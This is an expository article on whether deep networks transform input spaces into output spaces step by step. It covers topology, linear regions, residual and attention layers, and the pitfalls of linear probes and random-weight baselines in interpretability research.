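# Whether Deep Networks Turn Input Spaces into Output Spaces Step by Step

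## The claim and the network it describes

A deep neural network is a computer program that turns an input into an output through a series of layers. It might take a photograph and produce a label, or take a passage of text and predict the next word. Engineers choose the number and size of the layers, but they don't write the rules the layers follow. A training procedure adjusts the numbers inside the layers, called weights, until the outputs match a large set of examples. The finished network often works very well, but nobody can tell why by looking at its weights, of which there may be billions.

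Interpretability researchers try to explain how neural networks work, but they disagree about which units an explanation should use. The neuron-level account explains a network through its individual neurons and the connections between them. The mapping account treats each layer as an operation that transforms the whole space of possible inputs at once.

### A network as a chain of spaces

A network that sorts photographs into cats and dogs might take colour photographs 100 pixels wide and 100 pixels high. Each photograph is a list of 30,000 numbers, three for each pixel. Any such list is a point in a 30,000-dimensional space, called the input space, just as a pair of numbers is a point on graph paper. Almost all the points in this space look like static when displayed as images. Photographs of cats occupy a very small part of it, and photographs of dogs occupy another.

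The first layer turns those 30,000 numbers into a new list of, say, 500. Each of the 500 is the activation value of one neuron, and a neuron is a short calculation. It multiplies every incoming number by a weight, adds up the products, adds a constant, and passes the total through a fixed curve, the activation function. A common choice of curve is ReLU, which replaces a negative total with zero and leaves any other total alone. For neuron *j*, with weights w_j and constant b_j, and with x as the incoming list:

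h_j = max(0, w_j · x + b_j)

With the 500 sets of weights stacked into a table W, the whole layer is h = max(0, Wx + b). The next layer does the same to h with its own weights, and so on until the last layer, which produces two scores, one for "cat" and one for "dog". All possible pairs of scores make up the output space.

The list h is the layer's representation of the photograph. All the lists the layer could produce form its representation space, which has one axis for each neuron. Many writers call this space a "latent space" and call the layers between input and output "hidden". Chris Olah's *Visualizing Representations* (2015) describes a hidden layer's representation as a warped version of the raw data that is easier to classify.

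The same 500 numbers can be read as the activity levels of 500 neurons or as one point in a 500-dimensional space. Both readings contain the same information. The dispute is over which one gives an explanation that a person can use.

Language models complicate the picture. Most of them are transformers, which split a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keep a separate list of numbers for each token. A transformer layer does not replace that list. It computes an update and adds it on:

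h_new = h_old + f(h_old, the other tokens)

The running sum is called the residual stream. Every layer adds to it, so the representation has the same number of dimensions and the same axes throughout, and a late layer can directly read what an early one wrote. "Moving from one space to the next" therefore describes a transformer more loosely than it describes the cat-and-dog network, where each layer produces a new space.

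### Trim's version

Tristan Trim (2025), in *Zoom Out*, an article on the discussion forum LessWrong, plainly states a rather strong form of the mapping account, using the example of cats and dogs. Cat photographs form a distribution in the input space, a cloud of points that Trim takes to be continuous and connected. The dog cloud may touch it where a picture could pass for either animal. The output space has a quite different layout, with two axes on which (1, 0) means cat-like, (0, 1) means dog-like, (0, 0) means neither, and (0.5, 0.5) is for pictures that might be either.

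Trim calls these semantic spaces, because their locations have meanings, and calls what each layer does a semantic mapping. First the weights and constants rotate, slide, scale and skew the space. Then the activation function folds or squashes everything on the negative side of an axis, including any part of the cat or dog cloud there. The result is a slightly different space, which the next layer changes again. Training is a search for a series of these mappings that turns the input space into the output space. For Trim, the job of interpretability is to explain what the locations in each space mean and how each layer turns one space into the next.

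Trim is less sure about the spaces in between. Each could be a step from the meaning of images towards the meaning of labels, but Trim admits that this may be too simple, since a network might pass through a seemingly unrelated arrangement to pull two clouds apart. *Semantic Topological Spaces*, a follow-up from January 2026, goes further and proposes, as a hypothesis to explore, that the layers are steps of roughly equal size along a continuous path from the geometry of the input to the geometry of the output. If so, early layers should make sense as pictures and late layers as labels, and the middle layers should be the hardest to interpret. It would then be a mistake to look for a "cat" direction in the first layer, just as it would be to look for one among raw pixels.

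A reader of the follow-up asked what "input space" formally meant. Trim answered that it meant both the values the data can take and the real scenes that could have produced those values. The activations an experimenter can record are evidence about the values, but a claim about meaning is about the scenes, so it needs further argument to connect the two.

Trim's most distinctive claim is that location in a space has meaning, while direction has meaning only locally, if at all. On this view, a concept is a boundary or set of boundaries around certain places in the space. Trim's example is the point (10, 0) in the output space, which is ten times as far along the cat axis as a typical cat. If training never dealt with that region, there is no reason to read the point as "ten times as cat-like". What ends up there depends on the shape of the data and chance details of training.

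Many interpretability researchers hold the opposite view, the linear representation hypothesis, which says that a concept corresponds to a direction. In *What is a Linear Representation*, Olah traces the intuition to a famous result about lists of numbers that represent words. Subtracting the list for "man" from the list for "king" and adding the list for "woman" gives a list close to the one for "queen". The same step from male to female works for other words too. Trim allows that a direction might have a meaning in one neighbourhood and lose it further away, much as wind direction varies across a weather map.

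The two views overlap, because a flat boundary through a space marks off a region and also picks out a direction, the one at right angles to it. They differ only where the boundary curves or closes on itself, or where the same step means different things in different places. In a small experiment reported in *Neural Networks, Manifolds, and Topology* (2014), Olah trained networks to recognise handwritten digits with about 1% error, then removed the final layer, which divides the space with flat boundaries, and labelled each image by its nearest neighbours instead. Error fell by 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points, so location held slightly more information than the flat boundaries had used. Networks trained for the nearest-neighbour method from the start did worse, with 4 to 5% error, though Olah had made little effort to tune them.

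Trim's claim is most plausible when "position" means position relative to other inputs. Maiorca (2026), in *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds*, imagines two networks with similar accuracy that both represent a Persian cat. In one, the cat's coordinates begin 0.82, −0.34, 0.91. In the other, they begin −0.47, 0.65, −0.23, and the list is four times as long. A point's absolute coordinates depend on the random numbers with which training began. Maiorca argues that independently trained networks can still share the relations between points, such as the angles between related concepts.

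Trim offers all this as an alternative to the approach of Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), who look for algorithms in the connections between neurons in *Zoom In*. Their approach describes detectors for circles and textures, which Trim calls a natural but incorrect way of seeing what goes on. Trim also says the new approach could turn out worse than the old one, or combine with it. The article reports no experiments.

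It also leaves open the question of transformers. When a reader asked about them, Trim replied that every special design examined so far had turned out to be a very large plain network with rules on its weights. For example, a convolutional network, the usual kind for images, is a plain network in which the weights from distant pixels are zero and the remaining weights are the same across the picture. Trim suspected that something similar held for transformers but had not yet studied them. However, a transformer recomputes for each text how strongly each token should draw on the others. Those weights depend on the input, so a rule on fixed weights does not obviously cover them.

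### Where the idea comes from

Trim was unsure whether anyone else was working on this idea. Much of it is old, and part of it comes from neuroscience.

*Untangling invariant object recognition* (DiCarlo and Cox, 2007) asks how primates recognise an object in a fraction of a second when it almost never casts the same image on the eye twice. About a million nerve cells carry the image out of each eye, so a single glimpse is a point in a space with about a million dimensions, one for each cell. As a face turns from side to side, the point traces a curve. If the face can also nod, the possible points form a surface. DiCarlo and Cox call all the points an object can produce its manifold, which is the general term for a curve, a surface or their equivalent in more dimensions.

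If a flat boundary can separate the manifolds of two faces, Joe's and Sam's, a single later neuron can distinguish them by taking a weighted sum of its inputs and applying a threshold. The signals from the eye already contain the information about which face is present, but no flat boundary separates the manifolds at that stage. They are like two sheets of paper crumpled together, which never cross but can't be separated with a straight cut. DiCarlo and Cox propose that successive visual areas of the brain flatten the manifolds and move them apart.

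Their main evidence came from recordings of about 200 neurons in the inferior temporal cortex, the last of these areas in monkeys. Simple classifiers that draw flat boundaries could read an object's category from those neurons within 300 milliseconds, even when the object's position and size changed. The same classifiers failed on an equal number of simulated neurons from the first visual area of the cortex. This is good evidence that untangling happens somewhere between the two areas, although the neurons from the first area were simulated. It doesn't show how much each area along the way contributes.

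DiCarlo and Cox also thought that the field focused too much on single neurons. They compared this to studying feathers to understand flight. They simulated two populations of neurons that both separated Joe from Sam. In one, every neuron responded to identity and ignored pose, so each manifold shrank to a point and the pose was lost. In the other, each neuron tolerated only limited changes of view, but together the neurons preserved both identity and pose. *Toward a Geometric Theory of Manifold Untangling* (2023) extends the untangling problem to sound and video.

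Machine learning reached a similar idea through "factors of variation", the separate causes, such as lighting, pose and breed, that jointly produce an image. In *Representation Learning* (2012), Bengio and colleagues argued that a good representation should disentangle as many of these factors as possible and discard as little information as is practical. An invariant representation, by contrast, stops responding to whatever the task does not need. In *Better Mixing via Deep Representations* (2012), Bengio and colleagues hypothesised that deeper layers disentangle better, partly by unfolding the manifolds near which the data lie. Bengio saw encouraging signs of this in *Deep Learning of Representations* (2013), but also described an artificial task on which deep networks failed. The task became feasible when the input was already disentangled, so depth alone evidently did not guarantee disentangling.

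Olah's 2014 essay gave the idea its best-known pictures. One shows a network with four hidden layers gradually bending the plane until a straight line can divide two intertwined spirals. A second network fails on more tightly wound spirals. The essay also includes theorems about which shapes a layer can and cannot separate, and describes classification as the separation of tangled manifolds, such as those of cat and dog images. Trim names a Chris Olah article as one basis of the mapping view. In a comment on *Deep Learning Is Applied Topology* (2025), which builds on the 2014 essay, Olah later wrote that a decade of effort had yielded little from topology and that directions and circuits had been far more useful, but added that linear representations need not conflict with the idea that data lie on manifolds.

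The mapping picture is now textbook material. In *Neural Networks as Distribution Transformers*, Torralba, Isola and Freeman trace the input distribution, p_data, through the layers as it becomes p_1, then p_2, and finally p_out. Their example is a small classifier that learns to send points in a plane to (1, 0) or (0, 1), depending on their class. They point out that most training objectives can be read as a penalty on the difference between p_out and a target distribution.

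### Four questions

The mapping account has a gap, because the penalty applies only to p_out and doesn't require p_2 to be nearer the target than p_1. A network could in principle leave cats and dogs thoroughly mixed until its final layers and still earn a perfect score. To find out whether each layer brings the data closer to the output, an experimenter has to measure closeness at every layer, for instance by testing how well a flat boundary separates the two classes.

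Steady progress from layer to layer would not show that the network arranges images by meaning. If most of the cats in the training set were photographed indoors and most of the dogs on grass, the network could separate the two labels by background instead of by animal. A better test would be whether the network learns groupings that the labels did not dictate, such as separating tabbies from Persians when both are labeled "cat".

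Whether the layers are ordered steps is a separate question. "Step by step" suggests that the fifth layer needs what the fourth has done. In a transformer, each layer adds its update to a running sum, and that dependence could be strong or weak. If the updates barely depended on one another, swapping two layers would leave the total nearly the same. Measuring each representation in turn cannot show how strong the dependence is, so testing it requires removing or reordering layers and observing how the output changes.

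The equation for a layer gives some reason to doubt that the description explains the network without reference to neurons, as Trim wants it to. ReLU acts on each neuron's axis separately, so rotating the space just before that operation would change which points are flattened. Trim concedes that the most accurate account of the folding is that the layer applies its activation function, but prefers the language of folding because the other account brings neurons and circuits to mind. A geometric description could still be the better one for people to use, but it would have to predict what the network does with new inputs, or after an experimenter has altered a layer, without relying on the neurons for the answer.

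## What one layer can do to a space

A layer h = ReLU(Wx + b) first applies the affine map Wx + b to the whole space, which keeps straight lines straight and parallel lines parallel. ReLU then bends the space or collapses parts of it.

Any table of weights W amounts to a rotation (perhaps with a reflection), a stretch by some factor along each axis, and another rotation. The constants b then shift every point by the same amount. If a stretch factor is zero, the space is flattened along that axis, and points that differed only along it become the same point. This always happens when a layer has fewer outputs than inputs. The first layer of the cat-and-dog network turns 30,000 numbers into 500, so someone could alter a photograph in at least 29,500 independent directions without changing the layer's output.

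Any number of affine steps in a row is equivalent to a single affine step. Two of them, for example, give W₂(W₁x + b₁) + b₂, which equals (W₂W₁)x + (W₂b₁ + b₂). Depth therefore helps only because of the activation function between them. In a plane, ReLU leaves (3, 2) unchanged, moves (−3, 2) to (0, 2) and moves (−3, −1) to (0, 0). Torralba and colleagues point out that the effect becomes drastic with more neurons. In a layer of N neurons, the region where every coordinate is positive is only 1/2^N of the space, and ReLU moves everything else onto the boundary of that region.

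### XOR by hand

The smallest task that needs both stages is XOR ("exclusive or"). The inputs are two numbers, each 0 or 1, and the answer should be 1 when exactly one of them is 1. The four inputs are the corners of a square, and diagonally opposite corners have the same answer. No straight line can separate the two answers, because (0, 1) and (1, 0) have the same midpoint as (0, 0) and (1, 1), and that midpoint would have to be on both sides of the line.

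Two neurons are enough to fix this:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)
h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)
y = h₁ − 2h₂

| Input | After the affine step | After ReLU | y |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, −1) | (0, 0) | 0 |
| (0, 1) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 1 |
| (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 1 |
| (1, 1) | (2, 1) | (2, 1) | 0 |

The affine step flattens the whole plane onto one line and puts (0, 1) and (1, 0) on the same point. A straight cut still can't solve the task, because the point that needs a 1 sits between the two that need a 0. ReLU then lifts (0, −1) to (0, 0), which bends the line. The three points are now the corners of a triangle, so a straight cut can separate any one of them from the other two.

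Because of this merging, the layer treats all inputs with the same sum alike, so (0.5, 0.5) gets the answer 1, just as (0, 1) does. This doesn't matter for XOR, where the order of the inputs is irrelevant, but the layer would be useless for a later task that depended on which input was the 1.

### Stretching without tearing or gluing

Topology is the study of the properties that shapes keep when they are stretched. Its central concept is the homeomorphism, a continuous map that never sends two points to the same place and whose inverse is also continuous. A homeomorphism can turn the surface of a doughnut into the surface of a mug, since each has one hole, but it can't tear a surface, glue parts of it together or fill in a hole.

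According to *Neural Networks, Manifolds, and Topology*, a layer is a homeomorphism if it has as many outputs as inputs, its W is invertible (so it doesn't flatten the space), and its activation function is continuous with a continuous inverse. Any continuous function that is strictly monotonic (always rising or always falling) meets the last condition. Tanh, an S-shaped curve, qualifies, and so does leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative numbers by a small constant such as 0.2. Ordinary ReLU does not, because it turns every negative number into zero and so has no inverse.

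Olah used this to show that some tasks are impossible for narrow networks. In the example, one class is a disc of radius 1/3, and the other is a ring around it, between radius 2/3 and radius 1. Suppose every layer has two neurons and a tanh activation. If all the weight tables are invertible, the ring still surrounds the disc at the end. Any straight line with the whole ring on one side has the disc on that side too, so no line can separate them. If one of the tables is not invertible, the plane collapses onto a line or a point, and parts of the disc land on parts of the ring. Adding more layers of the same width doesn't help. Olah trained a network with one hidden layer on this task, and it settled at about 80% accuracy.

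A third neuron makes the task easy, and a one-dimensional version shows why. Suppose one class occupies the segment from −1/3 to 1/3 and the other occupies two segments, one on each side of it. No single cut on the line separates the classes. But if one neuron switches on above −1/2 and another above 1/2, the line becomes a bent curve in a plane, and a straight cut separates the middle from the ends. The layer has only changed how the line is placed in a larger space, without breaking it or needing to merge any points.

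Olah's proof does not cover ReLU, which can map different points to the same point. Ren and Lim (2026) covered this case in *Low-dimensional topology of deep neural networks*. They proved that a plain network whose layers are all d neurons wide cannot separate two classes that are linked in d dimensions if its activation function is continuous and monotonic. The disc and ring are the case d = 2, and two interlocked rings are the case d = 3. In their proof, each coordinate moves gradually from its old value to its new one. If one point starts below another on some axis, a function that never decreases can bring them level but can't make them swap places. So the classes may collide, which ruins the classification, but they can't pass through each other. One extra neuron of width removes the obstacle.

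This probably matters little for large image classifiers. Two loops can always be unlinked in four dimensions or more, and the layers of these networks have hundreds or thousands of neurons. Ren and Lim looked for links between classes in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, after reducing the images to three dimensions. They found consistent links in 27 of the 45 pairs of classes. In eight-layer networks without skip connections, non-monotonic activations beat monotonic ones by 1.2 percentage points on deer against dogs, a linked pair, and by 0.1 points on frogs against ships, which were mostly unlinked. Ren and Lim describe the evidence as suggestive and correlational, and a link in the three-dimensional version of the data needn't exist in the full 3,072 dimensions.

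### Do networks simplify shapes?

A network with ReLU can change the topology of its data, but it doesn't have to. Naitzat, Zhitnikov and Lim (2020), in *Topology of Deep Neural Networks*, tested whether networks do this using Betti numbers, which count features that a homeomorphism preserves. For a given shape, β₀ is the number of separate pieces, β₁ the number of holes that a loop could go around, and β₂ the number of enclosed voids. A flat ring has β₀ = 1 and β₁ = 1. A hollow sphere has β₀ = 1, β₁ = 0 and β₂ = 1.

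They built three artificial data sets, each with two entangled classes:

- nine discs filling nine holes in a larger disc
- nine pairs of interlocked solid rings, with one ring of each pair in each class
- nine nested sets in which a shell of one class is trapped between a larger shell and a ball of the other

They then trained at least 30 networks of each design, with four to ten layers and mostly 15 to 50 neurons per layer, until the networks classified the training data perfectly and misclassified about 0.01% of new points. At every layer, they estimated the Betti numbers of one class. They joined each point to its nearest neighbours and measured distance by the number of links between points, so that uniform stretching would have no effect.

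The numbers of pieces and holes fell through the layers, usually until a single piece without holes remained. They fell fastest with ReLU and slowest with tanh, which sometimes raised them along the way. The loops in the interlocked rings lasted longest. Deep networks spread the simplification over more of their layers, while in shallow ones most of it happened at the end.

The same happened with real data. For images of handwritten zeros, reduced to 50 dimensions and passed through ten layers of ten neurons, the sum of the Betti numbers began at 525. With ReLU it fell to 199 after one layer, 27 after three and 1 after six. With tanh it was still 266 after three layers and ended at 9. These counts are for the finest of three scales. The sum began at 6 at the next scale and at 1 at the coarsest. Most of the 525 features were therefore small gaps between sampled images, and it is hard to say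 how many belonged to the shape of handwritten zeros.

The tanh results are also odd, because a tanh layer with invertible weights is a homeomorphism and so shouldn't change any Betti numbers. Naitzat and colleagues attribute the changes they found to rounding, since a computer stores tanh of any large number as exactly 1. But their method uses only a finite set of points, so it can also show a merger when a network has only squeezed two pieces close together.

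Beshkov (2025), in *A Quotient Homology Theory of Representation in Neural Networks*, tried to separate the two possibilities by using the network's weights to check whether inputs from different parts of the space landed on exactly the same output. The older method measured distances between outputs instead. On smaller samples of the same three data sets, the older method again showed a rapid fall, while the exact method showed a much slower one. Much of the early simplification thus seems to have been squeezing rather than gluing. The exact method also has errors, because it examines only the parts of the space that contain sampled data and may miss mergers elsewhere.

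A classifier doesn't need to simplify shapes. The nine discs can stay separate as long as they all end up on the same side of a flat boundary. *RNNs perform task computations by dynamically warping neural representations* (2025) gives another reason to prefer geometry (distances and angles) over topology as a guide to a network's computation. Geometry changes continuously as the weights change, while topology stays the same across large classes of weight changes.

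### Trim's topological claims

*Semantic Topological Spaces* starts from the idea that the cat-and-dog distribution might have the same topology in the input and the output. Any path from one image to another would still exist in the space of labels, and only the geometry would differ. But Trim adds that a layer can lose information by projecting into fewer dimensions or folding the space onto itself.

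The qualification defeats the idea as a general rule, as Trim's own example shows. If we photograph a cat from every direction, always upright, the camera positions form a sphere. The network assigns two scores to each photograph. By the Borsuk–Ulam theorem, every continuous map from a sphere to a plane sends some pair of opposite points to the same point. So if the photographs change continuously with the camera's position, some pair of opposite views must get identical scores, whatever the weights are. The set of views and the set of scores can't be homeomorphic.

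Trim's weaker claim is that the output space of any neural network is a quotient of its input space. A quotient of a space is the result of gluing some of its points together. Gluing the ends of a piece of string, for example, gives a loop. This quotient glues together any two inputs that the network sends to the same output.

Trim's article originally said "subspace" rather than "quotient". A reader, AprilSR, objected that a loop is not a subspace of the string, since no part of an open string is a loop, and Trim corrected the article. Trim had also written that monotonic activation functions lose no information. Another reader, silentbob, pointed out that ReLU is monotonic but loses information, so Trim changed the condition to "strictly monotonic".

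Trim couldn't imagine the corrected claim being false but didn't know of a proof. There is a standard one, and Beshkov writes it out for ReLU networks. It needs the input set to be compact, which in a space of this kind means bounded and including its own edges. Pixel values between 0 and 1, with both limits allowed, meet that condition. The proof treats the network as two maps in a row:

1. The gluing map sends each input to the group of inputs that share its output.
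2. A second map sends each group to that shared output. It is continuous because the network is, and it never sends two groups to the same place because different groups have different outputs by definition.
3. When the input set is compact, a continuous map with this property automatically has a continuous inverse. The second map is therefore a homeomorphism between the glued space and the set of outputs.

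The compactness condition is necessary. For example, a string that lacks its last point can be bent round so that its open end approaches the start, which forms a complete loop without gluing any two points together. Trim's claim is true if we add this condition and take "output space" to mean the outputs that the network actually reaches.

It also establishes almost nothing about meaning. The proof doesn't depend on training, so the result also holds for a network with random weights, or for one that gives every photograph the same score and so collapses the whole input space to a point. One commenter raised much the same objection with Trim, arguing that topology adds nothing if the output's topology is whatever makes the network continuous. Trim agreed that it adds nothing immediately, but thought it led to better questions. One was whether all the images that a network confidently labels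 as cats really are cats, which only an examination of the images could settle.

Other papers apply the quotient picture to more specific questions. Beshkov and Einevoll's *A rank decomposition for the topological classification of neural representations* (2024) treats a network as a series of gluings and examines which architectures and weights produce any gluing. *Visual Language Hypothesis* (2025) assumes that vision sorts many images into a few meaningful states. It argues that smooth deformation can't do this sorting and that the network needs a target that supplies it, such as labels or matching text. On this view, the training objective determines whether the glued images belong together.

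That leaves Trim's hypothesis that the layers are steps of roughly equal size along a continuous path. Continuity alone is easy to achieve, since Olah showed that a layer with invertible weights and a tanh activation can always be represented as a gradual deformation, after swapping two neurons if necessary. The size and direction of the steps have to be measured.

Lange, Kwok and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Networks as Paths through the Space of Representations*, measured how similar each layer made every pair of images in a set of 1,000 test images, and defined the distance between two layers as the difference between their similarity tables. In image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, successive steps on the path from pixels to labels were nearly at right angles, and training brought them closer to right angles instead of straightening the path. For every 0.1 radians of progress towards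 the labels, a layer or block typically moved about 0.3 radians sideways. Residual networks, which add each block's output to its input, spread their progress fairly evenly over their depth, as Trim would expect, but VGG networks, an older design without that addition, did not. Lange and colleagues caution that their distances may not reflect how hard it is to compute one representation from another.

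The theory also depends on the network's design. *Bottleneck Structure in Learned Features* (2023) treats the layers of a plain network as the path that needs the smallest weights, and finds that this path does not become continuous as layers are added. It contrasts this with earlier work on residual networks, where the limiting path is continuous. Equal steps along a smooth path may therefore fairly describe some networks, but stacking layers does not by itself guarantee them.

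### A patchwork of flat pieces

"Bending" can be described more exactly for ReLU networks. Each neuron in the first layer is on or off, and the boundary between the two is flat, so it is a line in a two-dimensional input space and a plane in a three-dimensional one. These boundaries cut the input space into regions. Within a region, the pattern of on and off neurons is fixed, so the layer is the affine map h = Q(Wx + b), where Q is a matrix that keeps the values of the active neurons and sets the rest to zero. Later layers cut the regions into smaller ones, and the whole network is affine on each. The regions cover the input space without gaps, and the output does not jump at their boundaries.

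The XOR network has three regions, which depend only on the sum s = x₁ + x₂. The output is 0 when s is below 0, s when s is between 0 and 1, and 2 − s when s is above 1. Between s = 0 and s = 2, the graph is a tent with its peak at s = 1.

Depth can multiply the number of straight pieces in a graph. Doubling the tent's output and feeding it through the same two neurons again produces two tents, made of four straight pieces. A third pass gives eight pieces. Ten such layers contain 20 neurons and produce 1,024 pieces, whereas 20 ReLU neurons in a single layer can cut a line into at most 21. Montúfar and colleagues proved results of this kind for general networks in *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (2014). Real networks may not produce so many pieces. Beshkov recounts that the number of regions can grow exponentially with depth in the worst case, but that later work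 found the expected number grows only polynomially with the number of neurons.

Beshkov proves that a ReLU network can glue points together in only two ways. The affine map on one region can flatten that region, or the maps on two different regions can produce overlapping outputs. The tent does the second when it gives s = 0.5 and s = 1.5 the same output. Flattened regions were rare in the re-run of the Betti-number experiments.

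The description is also useful in practice. *Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks* (Satkiewicz, Corizzo and Pietroń, 2025) uses the affine map for a given image to carry a neuron's preferred direction back to the pixels. Using this method instead of ordinary gradients improved explanation quality in 46 of 60 comparisons.

The patchwork gives the mapping account an exact description of what a layer does to a whole space, but it identifies each region by listing which neurons are on. There are also far too many regions to inspect. With 30,000 inputs and 500 neurons in general position, the first layer of the cat-and-dog network alone would have 2^500 regions, or about 10^150. A usable explanation would have to group them, and the geometry of a single layer does not provide the grouping.

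### What residual connections and attention change

A layer with a residual connection computes x + f(x), so it can fold an axis at zero, which a single ReLU can't do. Since |x| = x + 2ReLU(−x), the layer can lay the negative half of the axis exactly on top of the positive half, preserving distances within each half. Trim describes ReLU itself as folding space, but ReLU maps the whole negative half to zero. One fold on each axis, with suitable shifts in between, is enough to unlink two rings.

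Ren and Lim tested this on two interlocked rings with networks only three neurons wide, starting each design from 30 random sets of weights. Plain ReLU networks did not exceed 92.8% accuracy at any depth. Residual networks reached 100% in their best runs at every depth from three to eight layers, and averaged about 97%. Plain networks with GELU, a non-monotonic activation common in transformers, also reached 100% at some depths. In many of the plain ReLU networks, accuracy fell as layers were added, so the gap came from difficulty in training as well as from the topological limit.

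A residual layer, which maps x to x + f(x), doesn't have to merge any points. If f(x) and f(y) are always closer together than distinct inputs x and y, then x + f(x) and y + f(y) can't coincide. Small updates to the residual stream may therefore rearrange the space without losing information, so experiments are needed to determine how much trained networks discard.

Attention changes what the "space" is. In a transformer, an attention layer updates token i roughly as follows:

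new hᵢ = hᵢ + Σⱼ aᵢⱼ V hⱼ

Here V is a fixed table of weights, and aᵢⱼ is the share of token i's attention that goes to token j in this text. Apart from any marking of its position, the word "bank" may enter the layer with the same list of numbers in "river bank" and "bank loan" but leave with different lists. A map that acts on each token's representation separately can't do that, because it gives only one output for each input. The layer transforms the space of whole sequences, which has four million dimensions for a text of 1,000 tokens with 4,000 numbers each.

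The shares depend on the input, so attention is not affine on flat regions and the patchwork description no longer applies exactly. Attention can still fold a space, though. Ren and Lim constructed a two-token attention layer whose output traces a rounded V near zero, close enough to |x| to produce a fold.

Trim was unsure whether the quotient claim holds for transformers. It does for sequences of a fixed length, provided that the vectors come from a compact set and every operation is continuous, as ordinary attention is. Designs that send each token to a few selected subnetworks can break continuity, since a tiny change in a vector may change which subnetworks are selected. But texts come from a finite vocabulary, so the texts of a given length are a finite set of isolated points. A continuous path of photographs might lead from a cat to a dog, but no continuous path of texts leads from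 one sentence to another. Such paths exist only in the surrounding space of vectors, most of which corresponds to no text.

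## How a layer's geometry is measured and what the measures miss

We can't see a 500-dimensional space directly, so claims about how a layer arranges its inputs rely on summary measures. A linear probe measures how well a simple classifier can read some property from the layer. A similarity score measures how similarly two layers, or two networks, arrange the same inputs. Both are easy to compute at every depth, and much of the evidence about step-by-step change depends on them. But either can be high or low for reasons that have little to do with how the network reaches its answers.

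### Reading a property from a layer

Suppose we want to know where in the cat-and-dog network the difference between indoor and outdoor photographs is easiest to read. We would:

1. freeze the network, so that its weights no longer change
2. run several thousand photographs through it, each labelled "indoors" or "outdoors", and save every layer's representations
3. train a separate linear classifier, the probe, on each layer's representations to predict the label
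4. test each probe on new photographs and plot its accuracy against depth

A linear probe can succeed only where a flat boundary separates indoor from outdoor photographs, so the plot shows how linear separability changes from layer to layer.

Some researchers use a small network as the probe because it can also fit curved boundaries, but this makes a high score harder to interpret. If a representation has lost no information, a large enough probe with enough examples can learn any task from it, so the score reflects what the probe learned as much as what the layer learned.

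Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to check whether a probe scores well only because it can memorise the task. They probed ELMo, a language model that represents each word in a sentence as a list of numbers, for part of speech, with 45 possible tags. They also built a control task by assigning each word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word occurred. The random tags follow no rule of grammar, so a probe can learn them only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. Hewitt and Liang define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

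A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 neurons scored 97.3% and 92.8%, so it was much better at memorising but hardly better at grammar. With only 10 hidden neurons, the probe still scored 97.2% on the real tags, but its score on the random ones fell to 80.6%.

The control also changed the comparison between layers. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 points against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer, which would help a probe that memorises. They leave open which layer better represents parts of speech. Small differences in accuracy between layers may therefore reflect how easily a probe can memorise at each one.

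Selectivity reflects the representations as well as the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on a control task fell substantially when the representations came from a model with random weights. If the control measured only the probe's power to memorise, changing the source of the representations should not have affected accuracy.

A control is most useful when it targets a particular shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict success from two language models' internal states at different points in a chain of written reasoning. Success rates differ between points, so a probe could do well just by detecting which point a state came from. The control shuffled the labels among states at the same point, which preserved this shortcut but removed any other link between states and labels. All 50 main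 probes beat the control, by an average of 0.28 in one model and 0.26 in the other, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

### Networks that have learned nothing

The other common baseline is an untrained network with random weights. Its layers still pass on much of the input in a form that a probe can use. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, gave networks 32 inputs, each 0 or 1. They could read the value of one particular input from the next-to-last layer of an untrained network with at least 98% accuracy. A similar score from a trained network would therefore not be evidence that training put the information there.

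In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied the same check to sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second model that learns to rewrite each representation as a sum of a few directions from a long list. Researchers hope that each direction stands for something a person can name. To test this automatically, they have a language model describe a direction from texts that activate it, then check whether the description can be used to predict which tokens activate it in other texts.

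Heap and colleagues trained SAEs on the Pythia family of language models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and on copies with randomised weights. In the larger models, directions from the random copies scored about as well on this test as directions from the trained originals, though the gap was wider in the smallest models. Scores fell to near chance when each token received a fresh random list of numbers every time it appeared, so the scores weren't arbitrary, but they didn't measure what the models had learned.

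In the random networks, a typical SAE direction responded to one token or a handful of tokens at every depth, which makes it easy to describe even though the network has learned nothing. In the trained networks, the directions became less tied to single tokens in later layers. Finding many directions that are easy to name is therefore weak evidence that a layer has built up concepts. A change with depth that random networks lack is better evidence.

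### Readable but not used

A property can pass these checks even if the network doesn't use it to produce its answers. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested whether a network uses a property by deleting the property and seeing whether the network got worse. They studied BERT, a language model that learns by filling in hidden words. They trained a linear probe on BERT's final representations, deleted the directions the probe relied on, trained a new probe on what remained, and repeated this until no probe did appreciably better than guessing the most common label. They then passed the remaining representations to BERT's own word-prediction step. As a control, they deleted the same number of random directions.

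BERT at first predicted 94% of the words correctly. Its accuracy was high because the words were visible in the input.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Word prediction without the property | Word prediction without random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 89.5 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 92.3 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Names of people, places etc. | 93.5 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
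| Grammatical relation | 76.0 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

The probes could identify phrase boundaries well, but deleting the boundary information did not hurt word prediction when the words were visible. Across the six properties, Elazar and colleagues found no correlation between probe accuracy and importance for word prediction. They suggest that BERT may use phrase boundaries in earlier layers but not at the end. When they hid the words, as in BERT's training, deleting the boundary information lowered accuracy by about one point.

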